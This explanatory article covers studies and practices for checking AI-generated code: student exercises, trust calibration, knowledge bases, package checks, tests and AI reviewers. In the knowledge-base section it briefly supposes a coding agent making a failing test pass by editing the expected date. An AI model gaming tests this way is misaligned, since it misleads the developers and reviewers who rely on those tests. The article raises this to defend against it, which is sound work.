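Someone who checks generated code has to suspect a fault, find it, repair it and decide whether to accept the result. Different exercises train different parts of that work. Nearly all the experiments so far tested students or beginners, usually in a single session, and few measured whether people got better at telling correct code from faulty code.

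### Repairing deliberately broken code

Current models usually get beginners' exercises right, which gives students little reason to read the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), the researchers addressed this by breaking correct code before students saw it. They tried this in 2025 in a graded take-home lab with five tasks, set in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland.

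A student described the task in ordinary language, and GPT-4o-mini wrote code for it. The platform then followed these steps:

1. It ran the code against tests that students couldn't see.
2. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. These failures often came from a prompt that described the task wrongly or incompletely.
3. If the code passed, the platform had the same model write five versions, each with a realistic bug, and ran the tests on those.
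4. The student received the first version that compiled but failed the tests. If there was none, the student received the correct code.

One task was to count the negative numbers in a list. A broken solution might look like this:

```c
int count_negatives(int array[], int size) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < size; i++)
        if (array[i] < 0)
            count += 2;
    return count;
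}
```

The correct version has `count++`, which adds one. The broken version counts every negative number twice, but it still gives the right answer for a list without any.

Students could run the hidden tests, look at a failed case, and then edit the code or send a new prompt. The platform didn't show which bugs it had planted. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students, where a session is one student's work on one task. The table covers sessions in which the first code the student received was faulty.

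| Student's response to the first faulty code | Failure related to the prompt | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Sent a new prompt first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Success after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| Success after a new prompt | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Median size of edit (characters) | 24 | 4 |

When the prompt was at fault, students' most common rewrites corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and output) or added details to the task. For the last success rate, 87.7%, the researchers counted a new prompt as a success if the model's next code would have passed before the platform broke it again, so most of these students still had a bug to fix by hand.

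The two columns aren't directly comparable. The platform planted a bug only when the prompt had already produced working code, so the students who got a bug were closer to a solution. The preference for editing was clear on the two easiest tasks but not on the next two, and the fifth task had too few planted bugs to tell.

Afterwards, about 52% of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than the model's. Many said they had practised reading code and debugging. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test students before and after the lab, so it can't establish whether the practice improved their skill or how long any improvement lasted.

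The study also provides little evidence about calibrated trust. Students could learn from the tests that the code was wrong, so they practised finding and repairing faults more than suspecting them. More than nine in ten of the code responses they received from the model contained a fault, so a student who distrusted everything would nearly always have been right. The same habit would lead to underreliance on an assistant that is usually correct. A version of the lab that left more of the code correct and had students accept or reject it before running the tests could train and measure that decision.

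### Learning how far to trust a tool

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when students see an AI programming assistant succeed and fail on a large program. The 71 students were taking an advanced software engineering course at UC San Diego, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot.

In an 80-minute class, the instructor explained how language models generate text, demonstrated Copilot's features, and showed cases where it was wrong. The students also tried Copilot on a small task. They then had ten days to use it to add a feature to IDLE, a Python editor with about 23,500 lines of code. Three times, they rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

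| Statement about Copilot (shortened) | Before the class | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
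| I prefer using it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Only three changes from one survey to the next were statistically significant. After the class, students felt more able to predict Copilot's behaviour and had a stronger preference for using it. After the project, they rated its output as closer to a competent person's.

The researchers also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the class, 49% said it had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, those figures were 39% and 37%. More than a third of the students now remarked that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work. One had repeatedly asked it which file contained a menu, and eventually had to find the file unaided.

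Shah and colleagues advise teachers to do four things:

- give students tasks of varying difficulty to do with an assistant, including some in large code bases
- make sure students can still understand, change, debug and test code without one
- explain how assistants generate their output
- demonstrate the features that help with large code bases, such as adding files to a request

The study didn't test this advice, though it is sensible. The researchers measured students' attitudes of trust, not whether they accepted the right code. Students who feel able to predict Copilot's behaviour may still predict it wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that the instructor's apparent endorsement may have raised the ratings. They planned to repeat the study with 200 students, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust*.

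### Committing to an answer first

People who write down their own answer before seeing an assistant's can compare the two, whereas people who see the assistant's answer first may judge it by whether it looks reasonable. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that make people think before they accept an answer.

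The task was about nutrition, not programming. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI was 75% accurate at identifying the ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

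When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, the figures were 48% and 27%. Participants without AI chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time, so the forcing designs reversed less than half of the drop in correct choices caused by the bad advice.

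Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% right compared with 56% without it. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably led to fewer right answers when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from these averages, that drop was about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%. For code, the tradeoff is worthwhile if accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting correct code.

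The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants rated these designs as more complex. Across the whole experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers that both removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

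People's preferences may be a poor guide to what helps them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, and the design that most reduced overreliance was not the one they found most helpful.

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in programming, comparing seven ways of making students engage with generated code against showing them the code with an explanation. In one, Lead-and-Reveal, students answered a question about what the next step should do before they saw that line of code.

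In the first experiment, 82 students did four practice tasks and then wrote two programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3, compared with 31.5 for the group that only saw the code, but with only 10 or 11 students in each group, the difference wasn't significant. In the second experiment, 42 students tried a revised version, and the advantage disappeared (55.0 against 57.6). Lead-and-Reveal brought students' confidence in their own ability closer to their actual performance, but it took about 14 minutes per task instead of 8.

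Neither experiment measured overreliance. The researchers prepared the solutions in advance to avoid errors, and they scored students on writing code, not on catching mistakes in it.

The book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests similar steps for reviewing an agent's work. A reviewer might have to give an independent answer before seeing the agent's, or name the failure they expect before seeing the test results. An independent answer helps only if the reviewer knows the rule or looks it up. The guide also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past such a step.

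### Explaining code before using it

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a tool that made people explain how generated code worked before they could use it. The 78 participants, who were students and recent graduates of coding courses, had 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing university courses. A third worked by hand, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with the tool, called an "Explanation Gate". GPT-4o graded each explanation and asked guiding questions if it was too weak.

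Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a bug in each person's program and gave them 30 minutes to fix it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time (minutes) | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate added about 16 minutes, but its users still finished sooner than people working by hand, who had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. At first, 72% of users called the gate annoying or an obstacle. Most of the explanations it rejected just repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

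The gate may have given its users a hint about where the bug was. The planted bug removed `await` from the code that saved a course, so the page could show a course that the program had not saved. The gate's standard question, "How does it handle state updates?", concerns the same part of the program. Of the gate users who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have fixed it because they understood their programs better, or just because the question drew their attention to the right lines. Testing users on a bug in another part of the program would help show which explanation is right.

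The repair task also came right after the building task, so its results don't show whether the benefit lasts. Because another model graded the explanations, the gate could pass an explanation that repeated an error both models made.

### Assistants that withhold code or teach

Some assistants make people do part of the work themselves. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Students who used an ordinary AI assistant and then lost access did worse than students who had never had it, but those whose assistant had guardrails to protect learning did not. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also cite CodeTailor, a programming tool that gives students a solution as scrambled lines to put in order. Students learned more from it than from receiving the finished code.

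*Flowcode* (2026) describes an assistant for creative programming that leaves blanks in its code and has no copy button. Some users said this made them read the code, but their comments don't show that they learned more. Extra effort alone may not be enough. In the Trio experiment, people who typed out the assistant's code did no better than those who pasted it.

In other proposals, the assistant still writes the code, and the teaching comes afterwards. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a prototype that works alongside a coding agent. The agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the concepts involved with a record of what the developer already knows. If it finds a likely gap, it adds a question to a queue that the developer can open at any time. A weak answer leads to a short lesson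 and a follow-up question.

In one example, an agent changes how a program retries failed payment notifications, replacing fixed delays with increasing, slightly random ones. SHIELD asks the developer to explain the point of the change. (It keeps many failed requests from all being retried at the same moment.)

The design follows six principles. Lessons should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's reasoning, stay out of the developer's way, appear only when they are worth the attention, suit the developer's knowledge, and end with a check that the developer has learned something. Mehra and colleagues, who work at Accenture, propose these principles and report promising feedback from demonstrations inside the company, but they have not yet run user studies.

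The second principle is a weakness for checking code, because a lesson based on the agent's reasoning doesn't give the developer knowledge independent of the agent. SHIELD could teach a developer the agent's mistake and then record it as learned. Linking each lesson to an outside source would reduce that risk.

Commercial assistants now offer learning modes meant to involve users more in the work. These modes resemble the patterns of use that went with higher scores in the Trio experiment. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming mainly by prompt, reports that nobody has evaluated whether two such modes released in mid-2025 improve users' understanding of the code.

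### Practice for working developers

Professional developers already have some of the skills these exercises try to build in students, so the results may not apply to them. Developers can still use the results to decide which habits to try.

A developer who predicts what code will do before running it has to form an expectation without the assistant. To test the earlier loop that leaves out the last day of the month, a developer could make up a three-day month with sales of 10, 20 and 30, and write down 60 before running the code. The result, 30, would then be obviously wrong, whereas a wrong total for a real month might look plausible.

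Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested an exercise in which students stepped through code and predicted the values of variables. In the second experiment, students who did the exercise averaged 64.3 when they later wrote code without AI, while those who were only shown the code averaged 57.6. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the exercise took about 21 minutes instead of 8. Developers would therefore do better to save it for code where a wrong result would be harmful or hard to notice.

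Debugging without AI exercises the skill that the Trio experiment suggested was most at risk. The Auckland lab shows that a large class can practice this way, though not that the practice works. How the exercise is set up seems to matter. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues had students repair three or four errors planted in generated code, the students reported much more frustration than those who were simply shown the code, and several found the errors confusing. Others said the hints gave away the corrections. A team could restore bugs it has already fixed and have a colleague repair them. The colleague could then compare their repairs with the original fixes.

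A developer can also explain a change to a human reviewer without the assistant's help. A colleague who knows the business can ask about a case the code leaves out, such as a customer who cancels halfway through a month. No experiment described here tested whether explaining changes to colleagues improves a developer's checking. In the closest test, the Explanation Gate, users explained code to a model.

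Planned unassisted work has even less direct evidence behind it. Mehra and colleagues note that researchers have proposed a minimum amount of unaided practice in aviation and medicine, but nobody has established how much a programmer would need. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who had worked by hand repaired the bug only slightly more often than those with the gate, and they had built much less. Doing everything by hand is therefore an inefficient way to practise, and METR's experience suggests that many developers would refuse to do it.

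Practice time without AI is better spent finding faults or working out what unfamiliar code does than on routine typing. If a team repeated comparable tasks over a year or two and recorded how long they took and which faults people missed, it could also see whether its developers' unaided work was getting worse.

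## Which records and tools let people check without relying on the assistant?

A developer who is good at finding faults still needs to know what the code should do. Suppose an English company's contracts make payment due a set number of business days after the invoice date. One clause says that when a public holiday falls on a weekend, the next working day counts as the holiday instead. A skilled debugger who hasn't read that clause won't know to check for it. A team can keep a written record of such rules separate from the assistant and use tools to check the code against it.

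### What to write down

A knowledge base for checking code can be a folder of text files stored alongside the code. Five kinds of entry are useful.

| Entry | Example | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation for the versions in use | The pandas 2 page on replacing text | The project changes version |
| Required behaviour, with worked cases | An invoice dated 23 December 2026 with three business days to pay is due on 30 December | The contract or regulation changes |
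| Properties that must always hold | A due date never falls on a day when the bank is closed | Somebody finds a genuine exception |
| Approved dependencies | A package's name, version and publisher, and why the project needs it | Somebody proposes a new package or version |
| Past failures | The input that exposed a bug, with the right answer | A bug gets past review |

Someone who knows the contracts should work out the cases on a calendar before seeing the assistant's answer. In the example, 24 December is the first business day and 25 December is a holiday. Boxing Day, 26 December, falls on a Saturday, so the holiday moves to Monday 28 December. The second and third business days are therefore the 29th and 30th.

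Each entry also needs its source, its date, the version it applies to and the name of whoever checked it. An entry on pandas without a version number could lead a reviewer to approve a call that stopped working years ago. The invented entry below shows the level of detail:

```text
Rule:         If a public holiday falls on a weekend, the next
              working day is a holiday instead.
Source:       Standard customer contract, clause 7.2
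Applies to:   Contracts signed since 1 March 2026
Worked case:  Invoice 23 Dec 2026, 3 business days: due 30 Dec 2026
Checked by:   Accounts manager, 12 October 2026
Status:       Verified
```

An assistant can draft such entries quickly, but its drafts should stay marked "unverified" until a named person has compared them with the source. For example, the assistant might read the contract and note that public holidays are not business days. The note is true but omits the clause about weekends, so any code or test written from it would omit that clause too. The note should stay marked "unverified" even if a second assistant confirms it.

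A person should also approve every edit to the worked cases, because an agent whose code returns 29 December could make the failing test pass by changing the expected date.

Old entries in a knowledge base need pruning. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experienced programmers who used rules files, which hold standing instructions for coding agents. The programmers admitted adding rules without revising the existing ones, and one said that a bloated file led the agent to apply rules where it shouldn't. A knowledge base could easily become bloated in the same way.

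Most of this is reasoned advice, and no experiment seems to have tested whether keeping such a knowledge base helps reviewers find more faults. The closest evidence is developers' own reports. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and received 2,590 usable survey responses. Among those asked about ways to ease code review, 40% had documented unwritten knowledge about the code base or seen others do it, and 19% chose this as one of the two most helpful measures. More (27%) chose having developers review their own changes before submitting them. The survey didn't measure whether either practice reduced bugs.

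### Giving the documents to the assistant

Developers can also give these documents to the assistant, which often improves its code, but a model can overlook or misread them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding information about real packages to the prompts of five models. For DeepSeek-Coder, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell from 8.39% to 5.77%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it barely changed, from 3.25% to 3.33%.

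Rules files have a similar weakness. One programmer told Ma and colleagues that his agent still tried to query the database directly, even though the file prohibited this in several places. The researchers built a tool, ZORO, that attaches the relevant rules to each step of an agent's plan and requires the agent to supply evidence that it followed them. In a test of 36 coding sessions, ZORO raised the share of rules that agents followed from 51% to 80%. But the agent itself produces the evidence of compliance, including any tests.

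So a developer who has given the contract to the assistant still needs to open it and compare clause 7.2 with the code.

### Checking the packages

Suppose the assistant writes this function for the company. The package name is a placeholder for one that nobody on the team recognises:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
from PLACEHOLDER_PACKAGE import public_holidays

def due_date(invoice_date: date, business_days: int) -> date:
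    day = invoice_date
    while business_days > 0:
        day += timedelta(days=1)
        if day.weekday() < 5 and day not in public_holidays(day.year):
            business_days -= 1
    return day
```

The function moves forward one day at a time and counts each weekday that isn't a public holiday. A quick run with an invoice dated 2 March 2026 and three business days to pay returns 5 March, which is right.

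Looking up a package in the registry shows whether the name exists, who published it and when. A package that first appeared last week deserves suspicion. But an old and popular package can contain malicious code too, and the lookup doesn't show what the code does.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a fingerprint of each package's contents. If the company's build system installs only what the lockfile lists, importing a new package fails until somebody adds it to the lockfile. The fingerprint also exposes any later change to the package's contents. It doesn't show that the package was originally safe, and an agent with permission to edit the lockfile can add any package. The team should therefore compare additions with its list of approved dependencies, which only people can change.

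It is also possible to stop a model from writing an invented name at all. Liu and colleagues' tool, PackMonitor, does this while the model generates its answer:

1. In advance, the tool turns a list of real package names into a structure that can tell whether the beginning of a name could still lead to a name on the list.
2. As the model writes, the tool watches for a `pip install` command.
3. Once the command begins, the tool sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a listed name to zero.
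4. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

Liu and colleagues used the 706,618 names then on PyPI. They tested five open models released in 2023 and 2024, running 1,000 rounds of prompts on each that were generated to provoke invented packages. Without the tool, 3.25% to 8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. With it, every recommended package existed, but answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate. Asking the models to check their own answers was much less effective, leaving 1.95% to 7.55% of the packages invented.

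The zero follows from the design, since the tool allows only names on the list. When the tool blocks an invented name, the model must continue with a real one, which could be unsuitable. An install that would have failed might then succeed with the wrong package. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They found that the models' scores on the HumanEval coding test stayed the same, but that test consists of short functions that seldom require installing anything.

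A list of everything on PyPI also includes any invented names that attackers have since registered. A company could give the tool its own approved list instead, but the version Liu and colleagues tested covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so it would not catch the import line in the due-date function or a package in a project file. The tool also needs the model's probabilities during generation, so most users of commercial assistants couldn't add it themselves. For them, controlling what the build system installs is more practical, and it works whichever model wrote the code.

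### Checking the result

The due-date function has a second fault. The package lists Boxing Day 2026 as Saturday 26 December, so the function treats Monday 28 December as an ordinary business day. For an invoice dated 23 December with three business days to pay, it returns 29 December, a day early.

A type checker would report an error if another part of the program passed the invoice date as text. But it can't check whether the contract requires 29 or 30 December, because both are valid dates.

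An editor that displays a program's values as it runs could show this for the 23 December invoice:

```text
day          business day?   days left
Thu 24 Dec   yes             2
Fri 25 Dec   no              2
Sat 26 Dec   no              2
Sun 27 Dec   no              2
Mon 28 Dec   yes             1
Tue 29 Dec   yes             0
```

Someone who knows the clause would probably notice that the function counted 28 December, which is harder to see in the code, but anyone else would just see a tidy list of dates. Ma and colleagues report that Ferdowsi and colleagues found developers had trouble validating generated code by running it because doing so was too disruptive, and that showing values continuously during editing reduced the problem. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a live display reduces the effort of a check (*c*), but the developer still has to know which input to try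 and what the answer should be.

A test written before the code can supply both:

```python
def test_boxing_day_on_a_saturday():
    # Contract clause 7.2; case worked out by the accounts manager
    assert due_date(date(2026, 12, 23), 3) == date(2026, 12, 30)
```

This test fails on the generated function. It catches the error because the expected date came from the accounts manager. If the assistant had written the test from the same misreading, the test would have missed the error, even if it was written before the code. The test also covers only one invoice, so another function could pass it and still handle New Year incorrectly.

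Property-based tests cover more ground. The developer writes down a property that must always hold, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. This example uses Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests:

```python
@given(dates(date(2026, 1, 1), date(2027, 10, 31)), integers(1, 30))
def test_never_due_on_a_closed_day(invoice_date, days):
    assert due_date(invoice_date, days) not in BANK_CLOSED_DAYS
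```

The list `BANK_CLOSED_DAYS` comes from the knowledge base, where somebody copied it from the official calendar. For an invoice dated 23 December with two business days to pay, the generated function returns 28 December, which breaks the property. If the developer had taken the closed days from the unfamiliar package, the test would never have failed, because the function skips every date in that package's list.

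The tool also has to find the right input. Boxing Day 2026 is the only holiday that moves to a Monday in this period, and a hundred random invoices would probably miss it. Ten thousand would almost certainly include it, as would a test that concentrates on dates around holidays. Even then, the property is a weaker check than the worked case. It would miss the error on the invoice with three days to pay, because 29 December is the wrong date but the bank is open that day.

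A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, for every possible input. If the specification requires the function to skip weekends and every date in the package's list of holidays, the proof would succeed even though the generated function gives the wrong due date. If the specification also includes the contract's clause about weekends, nobody could complete the proof until the function was corrected. Somebody still has to read the contract and write the right specification, and any proof also assumes that the list of holidays is accurate.

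| Check | Unfamiliar package | Holiday that moves to Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Quick run on a date in March | Only if the package won't install | Missed |
| Registry lookup | Caught if the name is missing or suspiciously new | Missed |
| Lockfile and approved list | Caught | Missed |
| Type checker | Reports the import only if the package isn't installed | Missed |
| Live values | Missed | Caught if the viewer knows the clause and tries a date near Christmas |
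| Accounts manager's worked case | Missed once the package is installed | Caught |
| Property-based test | Missed once the package is installed | Caught if the closed days come from another source and the test reaches the right date |
| Formal proof | Missed | Caught if the specification includes the clause |

The approved list and the worked case are the two checks that catch a fault most dependably here, and they are among the simplest. Both rely on something a person decided before the assistant wrote the code.

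After rejecting the function, the team should record which package it turned down, when and why, so that nobody has to investigate it again when an assistant next suggests it. The team can replace the package with a short list of dates from the official calendar. It should also record the failure, including the invoice date, the wrong and right answers, and the clause that the code ignored. The entry should mention that a run in March gave the right result, so that the next reviewer knows to try dates around holidays. If the team includes the assistant's explanation of the mistake, it should mark the explanation as unverified.

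### How much AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it, or recommends accepting or rejecting it. It takes little of people's time and may notice a fault that a tired colleague would miss. But in tests from 2026, AI reviewers missed a large share of known faults.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each of 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects to an earlier pull request that had introduced the code in question, then had AI reviewers examine that pull request. The two best reviewers ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own comments before submitting them. Each found about a third of the bugs overall, and they found 46% and 49% of those labelled high-severity.

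The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although the language models that graded its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments seemed sensible would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

The true detection rates could be somewhat higher or lower. The pull request that last changed a faulty line did not necessarily introduce the bug, so some reviewers may have had nothing to find. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already excluded bugs it classified as impossible to detect from the code, which should have made the test easier. It also wrote the descriptions that the graders compared the comments with. The study didn't include the newest models.

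*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more recent ones. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set. The reviewers could read the project's code and write and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering.

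| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2 or 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2 to 7 |

About 16.7% of the agent-written Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones, by the researchers' count. If 167 of 1,000 such patches were wrong, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 of the wrong ones and accept the other 79. It would also reject about 48 good patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83.3% to 90.9%. That improvement is worth having at about nine cents a review, but other checks would still be needed to find the wrong patches it accepts.

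This study calls for caution because an AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. There is also a conflict of interest. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses AI review to decide which changes go through, and Hanling Zhang is a member of the same organisation. They disclose all this, and they registered the plan for the Opus part before running it. The conflict of interest doesn't obviously explain the high acceptance rates, since a seller of AI review would presumably have preferred better results.

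The labels are a bigger problem, because accepting some of the 55 patches marked wrong may have been reasonable. According to a later analysis, also by Claude Opus 5.5, the bug reports for 32 of them may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Of the other 23, Opus accepted nine at medium effort and eight at high effort. But of the six patches where the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour, it accepted only one at either setting. The miss rate is therefore quite uncertain.

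In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the AI reviewer's feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. So a developer should read an AI reviewer's comments even when it accepts the patch. The developer may know that the defect matters. For example, the accounts manager would know this if a reviewer mentioned that the function ignores holidays that fall on weekends.

Results on artificial examples can greatly overstate how well models review code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and scored them with F1, which combines the share of problems a reviewer finds with the share of its comments that are right. The score was 0.847 on synthetic changes and 0.066 on real pull requests. It was 15 times lower for large changes than for small ones, which is a good reason to keep an agent's changes small.

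### Using one model to review another

A model from another company might make different mistakes from the one that wrote the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote and reviewed programs. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one.

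| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

After Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, 26 that had failed now passed and five that had passed now failed. After GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, three went from failing to passing and 13 went from passing to failing. Even the first pairing did no better than Claude working alone, and it cost about twice as much per problem ($0.44 against $0.23), so for these problems choosing the better writer was more effective than adding a reviewer.

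The difference between the two mixed pairings was not statistically significant, and newer model versions could reverse their order. But the lost programs show that a reviewer's rewrite can break working code, so every correction from an AI reviewer needs to go through the same tests as the original.

Contest problems also state everything a program has to do. In the due-date example, an AI reviewer from any company can't check the code against clause 7.2 without the contract. Giving the reviewer the relevant knowledge base entry should help, for the same reason that comments stating the convention helped in Zietsman's experiment. The worked case can then test whether the reviewer applied the entry correctly.

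### Could AI reviewers replace human ones?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new data, argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most code changes. It maintains that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge in a team, at lower cost than people. It also calls human review of AI-generated code a dead end, because agents produce code faster than people can read it and reviewers end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives the team only an appearance of safety. Under the proposal, independent agents would review routine changes. People would step in when an agent is uncertain, when the change is risky, or when the law requires a named person to be responsible.

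The criticism of human review is partly justified. None of the reviewer tests above had people look for the same faults, so they don't show whether a human reviewer would find more than a third of the bugs. Reviewers' accounts support the point about volume. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of those asked said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, while 19% said they had become less common.

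But the evidence for the replacement is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on agents' success at SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, where the best agents solve over 80% of the tasks. SWE-bench measures how well agents write code, and its tests are too lenient. Shen and colleagues report that, across 39 agents, 18.6% of the patches that passed these tests failed the stricter ones.

The two proposed safeguards also depend on abilities that models have so far lacked. The first requires several agents to review each change and agree on it, but agents often made the same mistakes in the missile-interception experiment, whose paper Monperrus co-wrote. The second requires agents to say when they are unsure, which they did poorly in the confidence tests.

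AI review also hasn't clearly reduced the workload of the people who use it. Of the people Newman and colleagues asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made their reviews faster. Yet those who used AI for review had, if anything, slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. About 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. Monperrus could answer that many of these developers were still working in the mixed arrangement that the paper rejects. Testing the proposal would require comparing similar teams with and without human reviewers and counting the faults that reach users.

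The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Monperrus expects developers to spend more of their time stating requirements precisely, as the accounts manager did by working out the December invoice. If that invoice becomes an automated test, a person may not need to read the loop that counts the days. Without such a test, the human reviewer is the only person likely to ask what happens when Boxing Day falls on a Saturday.

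A team can judge how far to rely on an AI reviewer by testing it on past failures from the team's knowledge base. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing reviewers on known defects before using them, and having them assist people rather than decide what gets merged. The team should give the reviewer the original faulty changes without the later fixes, and include some sound changes to see how often it wrongly objects. The reviewer must not have access to the failure entries during the test, because they contain the answers. The team should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.
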